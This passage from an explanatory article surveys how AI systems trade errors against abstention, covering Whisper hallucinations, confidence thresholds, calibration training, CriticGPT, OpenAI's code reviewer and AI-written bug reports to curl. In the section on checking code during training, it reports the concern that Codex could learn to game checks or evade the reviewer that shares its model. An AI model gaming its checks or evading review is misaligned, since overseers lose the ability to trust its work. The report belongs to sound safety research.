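| 0.6 (default) | 29.5% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 20.4% | 0.35% |
| 0.4 | 13.1% | 0.80% |

A threshold of 0.4 seems to give a good trade-off here, but the speech clips come from audiobooks, and it would probably discard more speech from a noisy ward or a hesitant speaker. On large-v3, lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced invented text only from about 47% to 46%. Placing a separate voice detector in front of the same model reduced it to 5% and discarded none of the audiobook speech. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that some software for running Whisper, such as vLLM, has no setting for the no-speech threshold.

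Training a speech recogniser to write nothing when no one is speaking can make it miss real speech. Whisper large-v3 wrote words on 26 of Zolkepli's 42 clips of room noise. A Malaysian version of Whisper, whose developers had added non-speech audio to its training, did so on only seven. But it recognised just 41% of a set of spoken phrases, compared with 70% for large-v3, and wrote nothing for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated. To address this, Zolkepli trained models on both silence and recordings of phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". The best of these models wrote words on one of the 42 clips and recognised 83% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words on 48% of real recordings without voices. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports cutting invented text over non-speech audio by more than 80% with no loss of accuracy on speech.

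### Chow's rule and the risk-coverage curve

Selective prediction means giving an answer only when a confidence score is above a threshold, and abstaining otherwise. In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out where the threshold belongs when the score is a correct probability. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, an abstention costs *d* and a right answer costs nothing. An answer with a probability *p* of being right costs 1 − *p* on average, so answering is cheaper than abstaining when

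p > 1 − d

If an abstention is a quarter as bad as a wrong answer, the system should answer only when it is more than 75% confident (a confidence target of 0.75). If its probabilities are correct, no other rule makes fewer errors while answering the same share of questions.

Real confidence scores are rarely correct probabilities, so researchers check how well they rank a model's answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers, six of them right. Lowering the threshold past one answer at a time gives this:

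| Confidence | Answer | Coverage | Wrong answers among those given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| 0.88 | right | 40% | 25% |
| 0.81 | right | 50% | 20% |
| 0.74 | right | 60% | 17% |
| 0.66 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| 0.52 | right | 80% | 25% |
| 0.41 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

A risk-coverage curve plots the last column, the selective risk, against coverage. With Chow's threshold of 0.75, the model gives five answers and gets one wrong. The total loss is 1 for the error plus 5 × 0.25 for the abstentions, or 2.25. The loss would be 4 for answering everything and 2.5 for answering nothing.

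The error in the third answer raises the selective risk more than any other. Because of it, a system that must keep its selective risk below 15% can answer only two of the ten questions. If that answer had the lowest confidence instead, the system could answer seven. The area under the curve, here the average of the last column, is 22%. A perfect ranking of the same ten answers would give 11%, and the difference measures how far the confidence score's ranking is from perfect.

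### Where the confidence comes from

Software can obtain a confidence score for a language model's answer in several ways:

| Signal | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Average the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its answer | Different wordings of one answer split the probability, and some companies don't reveal it |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | The number is often too high |
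| Probability of "True" | Ask the model whether a proposed answer is true, and read off the probability of "True" | It usually needs calibration |
| Disagreement among samples | Ask the same question several times and compare the answers | It costs several runs and misses errors that the model repeats |
| Semantic entropy | Group the sampled answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread | The same as for disagreement |
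| Probe | Train a small classifier on the model's internal activations | It needs access to the model and, usually, labelled answers |

Semantic entropy is the sum of −*s* × ln *s* over groups of sampled answers with the same meaning, where *s* is each group's share of the samples. Suppose a model is asked ten times for Australia's capital, and seven answers mean Canberra and three mean Sydney. The entropy is 0.61, however the answers are worded. If all ten answers mean Sydney, the entropy is zero, so the model appears more reliable when it is always wrong than when it is mostly right.

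Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) call such answers "confidently wrong" in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*. They compared semantic entropy with a correctness probe trained on a model's activations for questions it had got right or wrong. The figures below are areas under the ROC curve on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Each is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a right one.

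| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Neither entropy nor the probe is always the better signal. For Qwen, many right and wrong answers had near-zero entropy, so no entropy threshold could separate them, but the probe gave them a range of scores. Phillips and colleagues combined the two signals with logistic regression, which usually improved both the ranking and the accuracy of the error limits.

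Adding the probe matters most when the error limit is strict. With Ministral on biomedical questions, entropy alone couldn't bring selective risk below about 15% unless the system answered almost nothing. Thresholds tuned for lower limits on one set of questions let through far more errors on the next set, and adding the probe brought error rates closer to the limits. But on the hardest medical questions, adding it to semantic entropy didn't reliably help. The evidence comes from short answers by models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how often larger models are confidently wrong.

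*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) reports a small test in which a filter based mainly on consistency failed for a similar reason. Given two contradictory sources, GPT-4o tended to pick one and repeat its answer. The filter let through seven of the ten such answers, although the right response was to abstain.

In speech recognition, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that Whisper's internal activations indicate when it is likely to invent text (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*). Adjusting those activations cut Whisper large-v3's rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 87% to 27%.

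### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

The easiest way to make a model more selective is to change its instructions. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines three instructions: state your confidence, follow five principles such as telling the truth and not assuming things without evidence, and expect certain payoffs. In the main experiment, the payoffs are 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". The points appear only in the prompt and don't change the model's weights.

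In each test, the model first answers or abstains, and if it abstains, the researchers make it guess. The guesses show which abstentions prevented an error and which withheld a correct answer. The results below are for PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. The researchers set the threshold on stated confidence to give the same coverage as I-CALM.

| Model and method | Coverage | Wrong answers among those given | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
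|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
| GPT-5 mini, threshold on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |
| GPT-5 mini, I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 70% | 33% | 47% | 84% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, threshold on stated confidence | 71% | 33% | 48% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM | 71% | 32% | 50% | 88% |
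| Llama 3 8B, told to say "I don't know" if unsure | 0.2% | 12% | 100% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, threshold on stated confidence | 45% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B, I-CALM | 45% | 52% | 69% | 81% |

Llama with the plain instruction has the lowest error rate on the questions it answered, but it answered only two in a thousand. Error rates for models that can abstain must therefore be reported with coverage. Even coverage doesn't show that the plain instruction made GPT-5 mini withhold more than half of the answers it would have got right, which can be seen only from the forced guesses.

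Zong and colleagues measure how well a model chooses when to abstain by adding the share of errors withheld to the share of right answers kept and subtracting 1. They report that I-CALM improves this measure by 28.7% on average over the best alternative with the same coverage. The measure rose by 78% for Llama and 16% for Gemini but fell by 8% for GPT-5 mini, for which a plain threshold on stated confidence was slightly better.

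Removing parts of the prompt moved GPT-5 mini's operating point in different directions. The model answered 76% of the questions without the payoffs, and 43% of those answers were wrong. It answered only 25% without the request for a confidence figure, and 26% of those answers were wrong.

However, the models didn't use the payoffs to calculate when to answer. A right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above 70%. Under I-CALM, GPT-5 mini scored about 0.34 points per question, Gemini 0.37 and Llama 0.21, all below the 0.40 they would have scored by always abstaining.

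In a separate test, the researchers raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100, which makes answering worthwhile only when the model is more than about 99.4% confident. GPT-5 mini still got 42.5% of its answers wrong, compared with 41.8% before. When the prompt offered 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, the model should have stopped answering, but it still gave 68% of the answers it could get right. A larger reward for abstaining makes the model more cautious, so developers can adjust coverage by changing the payoffs, but they have to measure the result because they can't predict it from the announced values.

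### Training with every threshold at once

Training can reward a model for following a confidence threshold, but the obvious method didn't work in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers drew a random threshold *t* for each training question, stated it in the prompt with the matching penalty for errors, and used that penalty in the model's reward. The model became more cautious overall but abstained about as often whatever threshold the prompt stated. It declined too many questions even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carry no penalty.

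Their second method takes the decision away from the model. The model gives an answer and a confidence *c*, and the software shows the answer only if *c* is at least *t*. For a single threshold, the rewards are:

- 1 for a right answer
- −1 for a wrong answer
- 2*t* − 1 for an abstention

An answer with a probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average, so answering pays exactly when *p* is above *t*. The training reward is the average over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The software shows the answer at every threshold up to *c*, which is a share *c* of them, and abstains at the rest. The abstentions contribute the integral of 2*t* − 1 from *c* to 1, which is *c* − *c*². The totals are:

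reward for a right answer = c + (c − c²) = 2c − c²

reward for a wrong answer = −c + (c − c²) = −c²

A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can therefore expect

p × (2c − c²) − (1 − p) × c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The average reward is highest when *c* equals *p*. If the true probability is 60%, the average reward is 0.36 for a confidence of 0.6, 0.20 for a confidence of 1, and zero for a confidence of 0. Statisticians call such a reward a proper scoring rule, because giving an honest probability maximizes the average reward. The best possible average reward, *p*², also rises with *p*, so the model still benefits from getting more answers right. Giving more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1 produces a different proper scoring rule, with heavier penalties for confident errors.

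Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on mathematics problems and tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard ones. They then tested it on SimpleQA without training it on factual questions. They also tried taking confidence scores from the critic, a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train to predict the reward.

| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | ROC area of confidence | Calibration error | SimpleQA accuracy | ROC area of confidence | Calibration error |
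|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Averaged reward | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Critic | 39% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 44% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The small model became much better than GPT-5 at ranking its own answers to mathematics problems, though it solved far fewer of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the confidence reward reached 36% accuracy, so the confidence reward didn't make the model worse at mathematics.

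Ranking answers by confidence worked better on SimpleQA after training, and Wu and colleagues conclude from the results that calibration is a skill that carries over to subjects a model knows little about. But with a threshold of 0.5, the model's choice to answer or abstain was right for only 54% of the questions, while abstaining every time would have been right for 94%. The model must have answered at least 40% of the questions wrongly. A developer who reused the mathematics threshold for facts would get a very unreliable system.

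### Training the model or adding a filter

A developer can leave the answering model unchanged and train a separate filter for its answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compared this with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B. In its scoring, a right answer earns one minus the threshold, a wrong one loses the threshold value, and an abstention earns zero. With a threshold of 0.85, for example, a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85.

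The simplest filter used the probability Qwen assigned to "True" for each answer, calibrated on 500 TriviaQA questions. The learned filter was an add-on to the model, trained on 8,000 of its answers marked right or wrong and calibrated on the same 500 questions. The table gives averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on new TriviaQA questions and on NQ-Open, another factual test, without recalibration. During training, the trained model in the table answered each question with several thresholds.

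| Method | TriviaQA coverage | Wrong answers among those given | Score | NQ-Open coverage | Wrong answers among those given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | 57% | 74% | −0.279 |
| Model trained to answer or abstain | 28% | 22% | 0.009 | 10% | 49% | −0.023 |
| Calibrated probability of "True" | 20% | 23% | 0.024 | 11% | 64% | −0.031 |
| Learned filter | 31% | 15% | 0.042 | 10% | 43% | −0.012 |
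| Always abstaining | 0% | none given | 0 | 0% | none given | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the learned filter let the system answer more questions with fewer errors than the simple filter did, so it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. It improved results in all three training runs, while the changes to reinforcement learning helped in some runs and hurt in others. Most of the extra coverage came at the 0.85 threshold, where the simple filter released only two answers out of 2,000. Training the filter three times took about two hours, and the twelve reinforcement learning runs took nearly 24.

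On NQ-Open, every method scored worse than always abstaining. At a threshold of 0.85, about 34% of the answers the learned filter released were wrong, whereas a calibrated filter would have kept that below 15%. The learned filter still ranked answers fairly well, with a ROC area of 0.79, so the problem was more with its probabilities than its ranking. Recalibrating on a few hundred labelled questions from the new source might help, but Terven and colleagues didn't try it.

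Some of these errors were correct answers that the software marked wrong because their wording didn't match a listed answer. In a review of 62 answers marked wrong, 40 were right. The researchers didn't choose these 62 to represent all the answers, so the review can't be used to correct the table. With the reviewed labels, the learned filter kept its lead on TriviaQA but still showed no gain on NQ-Open over always abstaining.

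The threshold in the prompt also had little effect on the trained model. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced coverage on TriviaQA by only two percentage points. The training method may be partly responsible. It compared each response's reward with the average for the other seven responses to the same question. If all eight were answers, each reward had the same threshold subtracted from it, so the threshold's value did not affect the comparison. The model could learn about the threshold only from groups that included both answers and abstentions. A filter avoids this problem because the software applies the threshold.

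### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal abstention uses conformal risk control to keep the average share of all questions answered wrongly within a chosen limit. Terven and colleagues point out that this guarantee is easy to misread because it doesn't limit the share of answers that are wrong. A system that answers ten of every 100 questions and gets five wrong meets a 5% limit, even though half of its answers are wrong.

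Selective risk is harder to limit because, like precision, it can get worse when the threshold rises. In the example with ten answers, raising the threshold so that the model gives three answers instead of six increases the risk from 17% to 33%. Engineers can instead use Clopper-Pearson bounds, which they make stricter the more thresholds they try. If they try ten thresholds and want to be 95% sure that all the bounds hold, they need a 99.5% bound for each. For ten errors in 1,000 answers, that raises the upper bound on the risk from 1.7% to about 2.1%.

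*When the Model Shouldn't Cite* (Rushdi, Khan and Akengin, ICML 2026) applies such bounds to quotations from the Qur'an and the Hadith, the recorded sayings of Muhammad. Language models sometimes misquote these texts, and many believers would consider an invented verse worse than no answer. A 2025 competition on detecting and correcting such errors required a label for every passage, but Rushdi and colleagues let their system abstain. It collected outputs from seven models for each passage, measured how far the models disagreed with the majority, and abstained when disagreement was high.

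The system beat the competition's reference score once it abstained on 14% of passages. When it abstained on 44%, it answered 94% of the rest correctly. These results come from the competition's development set because the test labels aren't public. The comparison with the reference score is therefore indirect. If most of the system's seven models have learned the same misquotation, they will agree on it, and the system will accept it with high confidence.

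## Automated reviewers: finding more faults and inventing more

A model reviewing code can report any number of bugs, while a model answering a factual question can only give one answer or abstain. Saying nothing about a suspicious line of code is the reviewer's equivalent of abstaining. If developers push the reviewer to report more bugs, it usually finds more real ones and also describes some that don't exist.

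### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI built an early reviewer of this kind, CriticGPT, to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT learns from those ratings, so training may reward a bug that the raters overlook. CriticGPT reads a question and ChatGPT's answer, then writes a critique in which each comment is attached to a quoted piece of the code.

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, needed code with known faults to train and test their critic model. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then describe each bug as if they had found it while reviewing someone else's work. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the planted bugs noticeably harder to find.

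The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one based on the contractor's own description. They answered these questions on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did the critique point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick, meaning a trivial complaint?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
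- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

The first two questions measure something like recall, and the fourth measures something like precision. A second network, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings. Reinforcement learning then adjusted CriticGPT to receive higher predicted ratings.

CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without help. McAleese and colleagues also tested it on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made by itself and a contractor had noticed. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of these bugs to human ones 63% of the time. But its critiques contained fake problems and nitpicks much more often than human ones did.

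The length of the critiques explains part of both results. The contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but McAleese and colleagues think they caught fewer bugs than the models mainly because they wrote fewer comments. A longer critique is more likely to include any particular bug, and also more likely to include a false comment. The rating form exaggerates the second effect because raters use it to judge whether a critique has *at least one* fake problem. If one comment in ten is false, a critique with two comments has a 19% chance of containing a false one, and a critique with five has a 41% chance, although the individual comments are equally reliable.

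### A bonus for each comment

McAleese and colleagues used this link between length and errors to make CriticGPT's operating point adjustable. Their search method, Force Sampling Beam Search, works as follows:

1. Force the model to start a comment by quoting part of the code, and sample four continuations.
2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the ending of each, force the model to start another comment, and sample four continuations of each, which gives eight new critiques.
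4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been four rounds. The first round produces four critiques and the other three produce eight each, so there are 28 candidates.
5. From all 28, choose the critique with the highest total of reward score + bonus × number of comments.

Suppose a program has four bugs and the choice comes down to three candidates:

| Critique | Real bugs | Invented bugs | Reward score | Total with a bonus of 0.1 | Total with a bonus of 0.3 | Total with a bonus of 0.5 |
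|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3.0 | **3.2** | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2.6 | 3.0 | **3.8** | 4.6 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 | **4.8** |

With a bonus of 0.1, the search selects A, which has 50% recall and 100% precision. With a bonus of 0.3 it selects B, which has 75% for both, and with a bonus of 0.5 it selects C, which has 100% recall and 67% precision. Going from A to B adds two comments and lowers the reward score by 0.4, or 0.2 per comment, so the search selects B over A once the bonus exceeds 0.2. Raising the bonus therefore works like lowering a decision threshold. It needs no retraining and can use the same 28 candidates.

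McAleese and colleagues tried four bonuses, which produced critiques averaging two, three, four and five comments. They used the one that produced four as CriticGPT's standard setting. The same search also made the ordinary ChatGPT model more comprehensive, but no bonus gave it high precision.

OpenAI's researchers couldn't establish which setting was best for improving ChatGPT, because it was too expensive to collect a separate set of ratings at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the results. OpenAI's summary, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that raters sometimes make mistakes after seeing an invented bug, so a critique that catches more bugs doesn't necessarily lead to better ratings.

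### People and models together

In another experiment, contractors started from a critique that CriticGPT had written. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as the models' but had fewer fake problems and nitpicks. On a plot of comprehensiveness against false claims, these teams did better than the models alone could at any setting. A person who checks each comment adds information about which ones are false, while the bonus only changes how many comments the critique includes.

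The advantage was limited to false claims. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60% of the time, about the same as the 63% for CriticGPT alone. Help from a critic also made no significant difference when contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a very hard programming problem was correct, and the critics couldn't spot the bugs in those solutions either.

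CriticGPT also found errors in answers that a person had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, contractors who read the critique judged in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second raters who saw no critique lowered the rating that much for only 6% of such answers. Some of the contractors may have been persuaded by invented faults. Even if every lower rating was justified, about three in four of CriticGPT's claims about these answers didn't reveal a serious problem.

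### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI's later code reviewer works on whole software projects and sends its comments to the engineers who wrote the code. It is part of Codex, the company's programming system. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately accepted lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because engineers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high value of:

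P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a certain bug would cost 60 minutes to fix later, an engineer needs 10 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm does another 15 minutes' worth of damage because the engineer trusts the next comment less. If the reviewer is 50% sure of the bug, the comment is worth 30 − 10 − 7.5, or 12.5 minutes. If it is 20% sure, the comment is worth 12 − 10 − 12, or −10 minutes. The general rule is to comment when

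P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

In this case the threshold is 25/75, or 33%. For a security hole that would take up 1,000 minutes, it falls to about 2.5%. For an unclear variable name that would take up 5 minutes of someone's time, the threshold is above 100%, so the comment isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give a similar example, a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook. The formula for the message filter never gives a threshold above 100%, because it doesn't include the effort of checking a correct flag.

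Users adjust the reviewer's operating point through written guidelines rather than a numerical threshold. In OpenAI's tests, these guidelines ranged from reporting only critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. When told to share more, the reviewer found more real bugs but also raised more false alarms. Teams can put their own guidelines in a file in their project, so a team that writes banking software could ask for more warnings than one that builds prototypes.

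Giving the reviewer more information reduced both kinds of error. Many earlier systems saw only the *diff*, the lines that a programmer had added or removed. Such a reviewer would raise a false alarm about a function that divides by a number without checking for zero, even if another file ensures that the number is never zero. It would also miss a bug that appears only when the new lines interact with old ones. When Trębacz and colleagues let GPT-5 run programs and read the whole repository, meaning all of a project's code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

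### What acceptance measures

Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote on its own, and that 46% of those comments led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on changes written by people. These figures come from the product's developer and measure acceptance, which is only a proxy for precision.

Authors may ignore a correct comment because the bug is too small to fix, or follow a wrong one because that is quicker than arguing. Suppose 70 of 100 comments are correct. If authors act on 45 of the correct ones and five of the wrong ones, acceptance is 50% but precision is 70%. The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret, because the reviewer may be less accurate on code written by Codex, or people may take less trouble over code they didn't write.

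Such figures also depend on how changes without suggestions are counted. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), which describes another company's review bot, defines precision as the share of the bot's suggestions that programmers adopted, and counts a change with no suggestions as having perfect precision. If a bot comments on half of all changes and programmers adopt half its suggestions on each, its average precision across all changes is 75%, although programmers rejected half of its suggestions. The rule makes some sense because good code often needs no comment, but it would also give a bot that never comments a score of 100%.

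### Checking code during training

Codex's training also uses automated checks on the code it writes, and Trębacz and colleagues accept many more false alarms from these checks than from the reviewer that engineers see. If a check misses a bug, the model may be rewarded for it and learn to write more bugs like it. A false alarm wrongly withholds a reward from good code, but it doesn't take 10 minutes of an engineer's time. The checks can also use extra information about the task, while a reviewer of real projects often has to guess what the programmer intended.

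False alarms in training still do harm if they are consistent. A check that often flags short functions would teach the model to avoid them, however good they were. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model can learn overly cautious or stylised habits to pass a check, so they train the human-facing reviewer as a separate task. They also watch for signs that Codex is learning to evade review, since the same underlying model writes the code and reviews it. They say the reviewer remains similarly effective on both kinds of code, but they have no direct measure of whether Codex evades it.

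### AI-written reports to curl

OpenAI can tune its reviewer to protect its users' time, but people who send bug reports to strangers have less reason to avoid false alarms. The maintainers of curl, a free data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, used to pay rewards for reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit. During 2025 they received a flood of AI-written reports about vulnerabilities that didn't exist. Sending a false report took almost no effort, but the maintainers had to investigate it. According to LWN, a news site about Linux, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg asked reporters to declare their use of AI, banned those who used it, and shamed them in public. None of this stopped the reports, and curl ended the rewards at the start of 2026.

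AI tools were already helping curl by then. In September 2025 a security researcher, Joshua Rogers, sent the maintainers more than 200 suspected faults, most of them found with an AI code analyser called ZeroPath. Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, reports that the list led to about 50 fixes and that remarkably few of the issues were complete false positives. The maintainers considered many of the others too minor to fix or didn't quite agree with them. By mid-October they had gone through 809 issues from ZeroPath and another tool, Aisle, and confirmed and fixed about 15%, according to Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*.

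The invented reports had largely stopped by the spring of 2026. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), reports were arriving about twice as often as in 2025, and the share describing a real vulnerability was back to 15% or 16%, at least as high as in 2024. Many of the others described real bugs that weren't vulnerabilities. Maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Django, Python and other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend, though their numbers varied.

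Whether these tools are precise depends on what counts as a hit, as the results of two scans with Anthropic's systems show. The first used the company's Mythos model and the second a service called OSS-Scanner:

| Scan | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed | Real bugs but not vulnerabilities | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos, May 2026 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 | 5 | 36 | 4 |

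The Mythos figures come from Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), and the others from Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. OSS-Scanner's precision was 11% for vulnerabilities but 91% for bugs of any kind. Its main error was exaggerating how serious the bugs were. Following the advice in one finding would have created the vulnerability it described. Mythos also listed about twenty ordinary bugs with barely any false positives, and Stenberg presumes it had a high threshold for certainty.

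The maintainers' standard also changes. They had been getting stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which lowers the measured precision of every tool. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, mentions that in April 2026 they confirmed one vulnerability and decided the same day that it was just a bug.

Even accurate reports can overwhelm their recipients. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg complains that AI-written reports are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. In May 2026 curl was getting more than one security report a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. The maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July. In OpenAI's formula, the effort of checking applies to correct reports too, and it rises when the people checking are exhausted. A correct report can also save little, because many of the bugs that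 AI tools find have never affected a user. Nine in ten of OSS-Scanner's findings were real, but Stenberg is prepared to reconsider curl's participation if they remain so trivial.

### Recall when nobody knows how many bugs there are

Recall is as hard to measure for bug-finding tools as it was in the early retrieval tests, and a short list of findings doesn't mean that few bugs are left. Before Rogers sent his first list, curl had already been checked with compilers, several code analysers and years of automated testing, and the maintainers had fixed everything those tools reported.

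The Mythos scan found one vulnerability, which the maintainers planned to fix in the June release. About halfway through the work on that release, they had confirmed twelve. If the other eleven were already in the code that Mythos scanned, its recall was at most one in twelve, or 8%. It could be even lower, because later searches kept finding more vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, announced 22 fixes for the October release, including one for a high-severity flaw, though some of the flaws may be in newer code.

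Developers often measure recall against a list of known bugs rather than all the bugs in the code. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer different amounts of computing power and measured how many issues it found from a list that an earlier reviewer had produced and people had confirmed. It found a large share of them even with little computing power, but the test doesn't count bugs that the earlier reviewer missed. OpenHands has a similar problem. It defines recall as the share of adopted suggestions that came from its bot rather than from a person, so a bug that nobody noticed doesn't lower the figure.

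Comparing the bugs found by two independent reviewers gives a rough estimate of the total number of bugs. Suppose one finds 40 real bugs, the other finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The first reviewer found a third of the second one's bugs. If it also found a third of all bugs, there are about 120 in total. But reviewers tend to find the same easy bugs, so their lists overlap more than they would by chance. This makes the estimated total too low and both reviewers' recall seem higher than it is.

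Planting bugs avoids this problem because the testers know how many they inserted. If they plant 20 and the reviewer finds 15, its recall on planted bugs is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 53% to 89%. Planted bugs also make critiques easier to judge. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed much more often about whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

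The result applies to natural bugs only if they are about as easy to find as planted ones. In the CriticGPT experiments, the planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than the natural ones. CriticGPT was trained mostly on planted bugs, and it learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among those bugs. Without the search method, it could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs, although it was better at catching planted ones. The natural test set was not representative either, since it contained only bugs people had already noticed.

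Testers also have to make sure the edits don't reveal where the bugs were planted. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code, and small models had difficulty doing so, which suggests the edits left no obvious traces.

Planted bugs alone aren't enough to measure precision. If a reviewer makes five comments and one matches the planted bug, the other four may be inventions or real bugs that were already there, so someone has to check them. In August 2025, teams in a contest run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, used AI to search for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in curl and other projects. Stenberg expected that the teams had also found some genuine ones.

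Software teams can also count the bugs that turn up after review. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer changes now need a follow-up fix after OpenAI's engineers merge them, but they give no figure. This count includes bugs that no reviewer reported, but it misses those that haven't caused trouble yet, some of which an attacker may find first.

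## Scoring correct answers, errors and abstentions

A tester who asks a model factual questions with known answers can count every response as correct, wrong or an abstention. A complete count isn't possible in a search for bugs, because nobody knows how many bugs a program contains. Most rankings reduce the three counts to a single metric, and the choice of metric can determine which model ranks first.

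### Different winners from the same results

Suppose three models take the same 100-question test. One guesses at almost everything, one answers about half, and one rarely answers. The best figure for each measure is in bold.

| | Frequent guesser | Selective model | Near-silent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 40 | 2 |
| Wrong | 36 | 12 | 1 |
| Abstained | 4 | 48 | 97 |
| Accuracy | **60%** | 40% | 2% |
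| Right minus wrong | 24 | **28** | 1 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 36% | 12% | **1%** |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 38% | **23%** | 33% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 90% | 20% | **1%** |

The last row uses a common definition of the hallucination rate. By that measure, the near-silent model scores best by a wide margin, although it gave only three answers and one of them was wrong.

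The best model for a user depends on how heavily they would penalize wrong answers. The frequent guesser scores highest if the penalty is below 0.83 points, and the selective model scores highest if it is between 0.83 and 3.33. The near-silent model doesn't score highest at any penalty. Above 3.33, all three score below zero, so a program that always said "I don't know" would beat them. These boundaries correspond to confidence targets of 45% and 77%.

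### What a hallucination rate is a share of

The last three rows of the table show the same wrong answers as a share of different totals, and people call all three results hallucination rates. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% of all questions, 54% of those it answered, and 33% of those it got wrong or abstained on.

A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs the share of answers that are wrong, which is one minus precision. The share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly, including abstentions, is closer to a false-alarm rate. It doesn't penalise a model just for answering few questions correctly.

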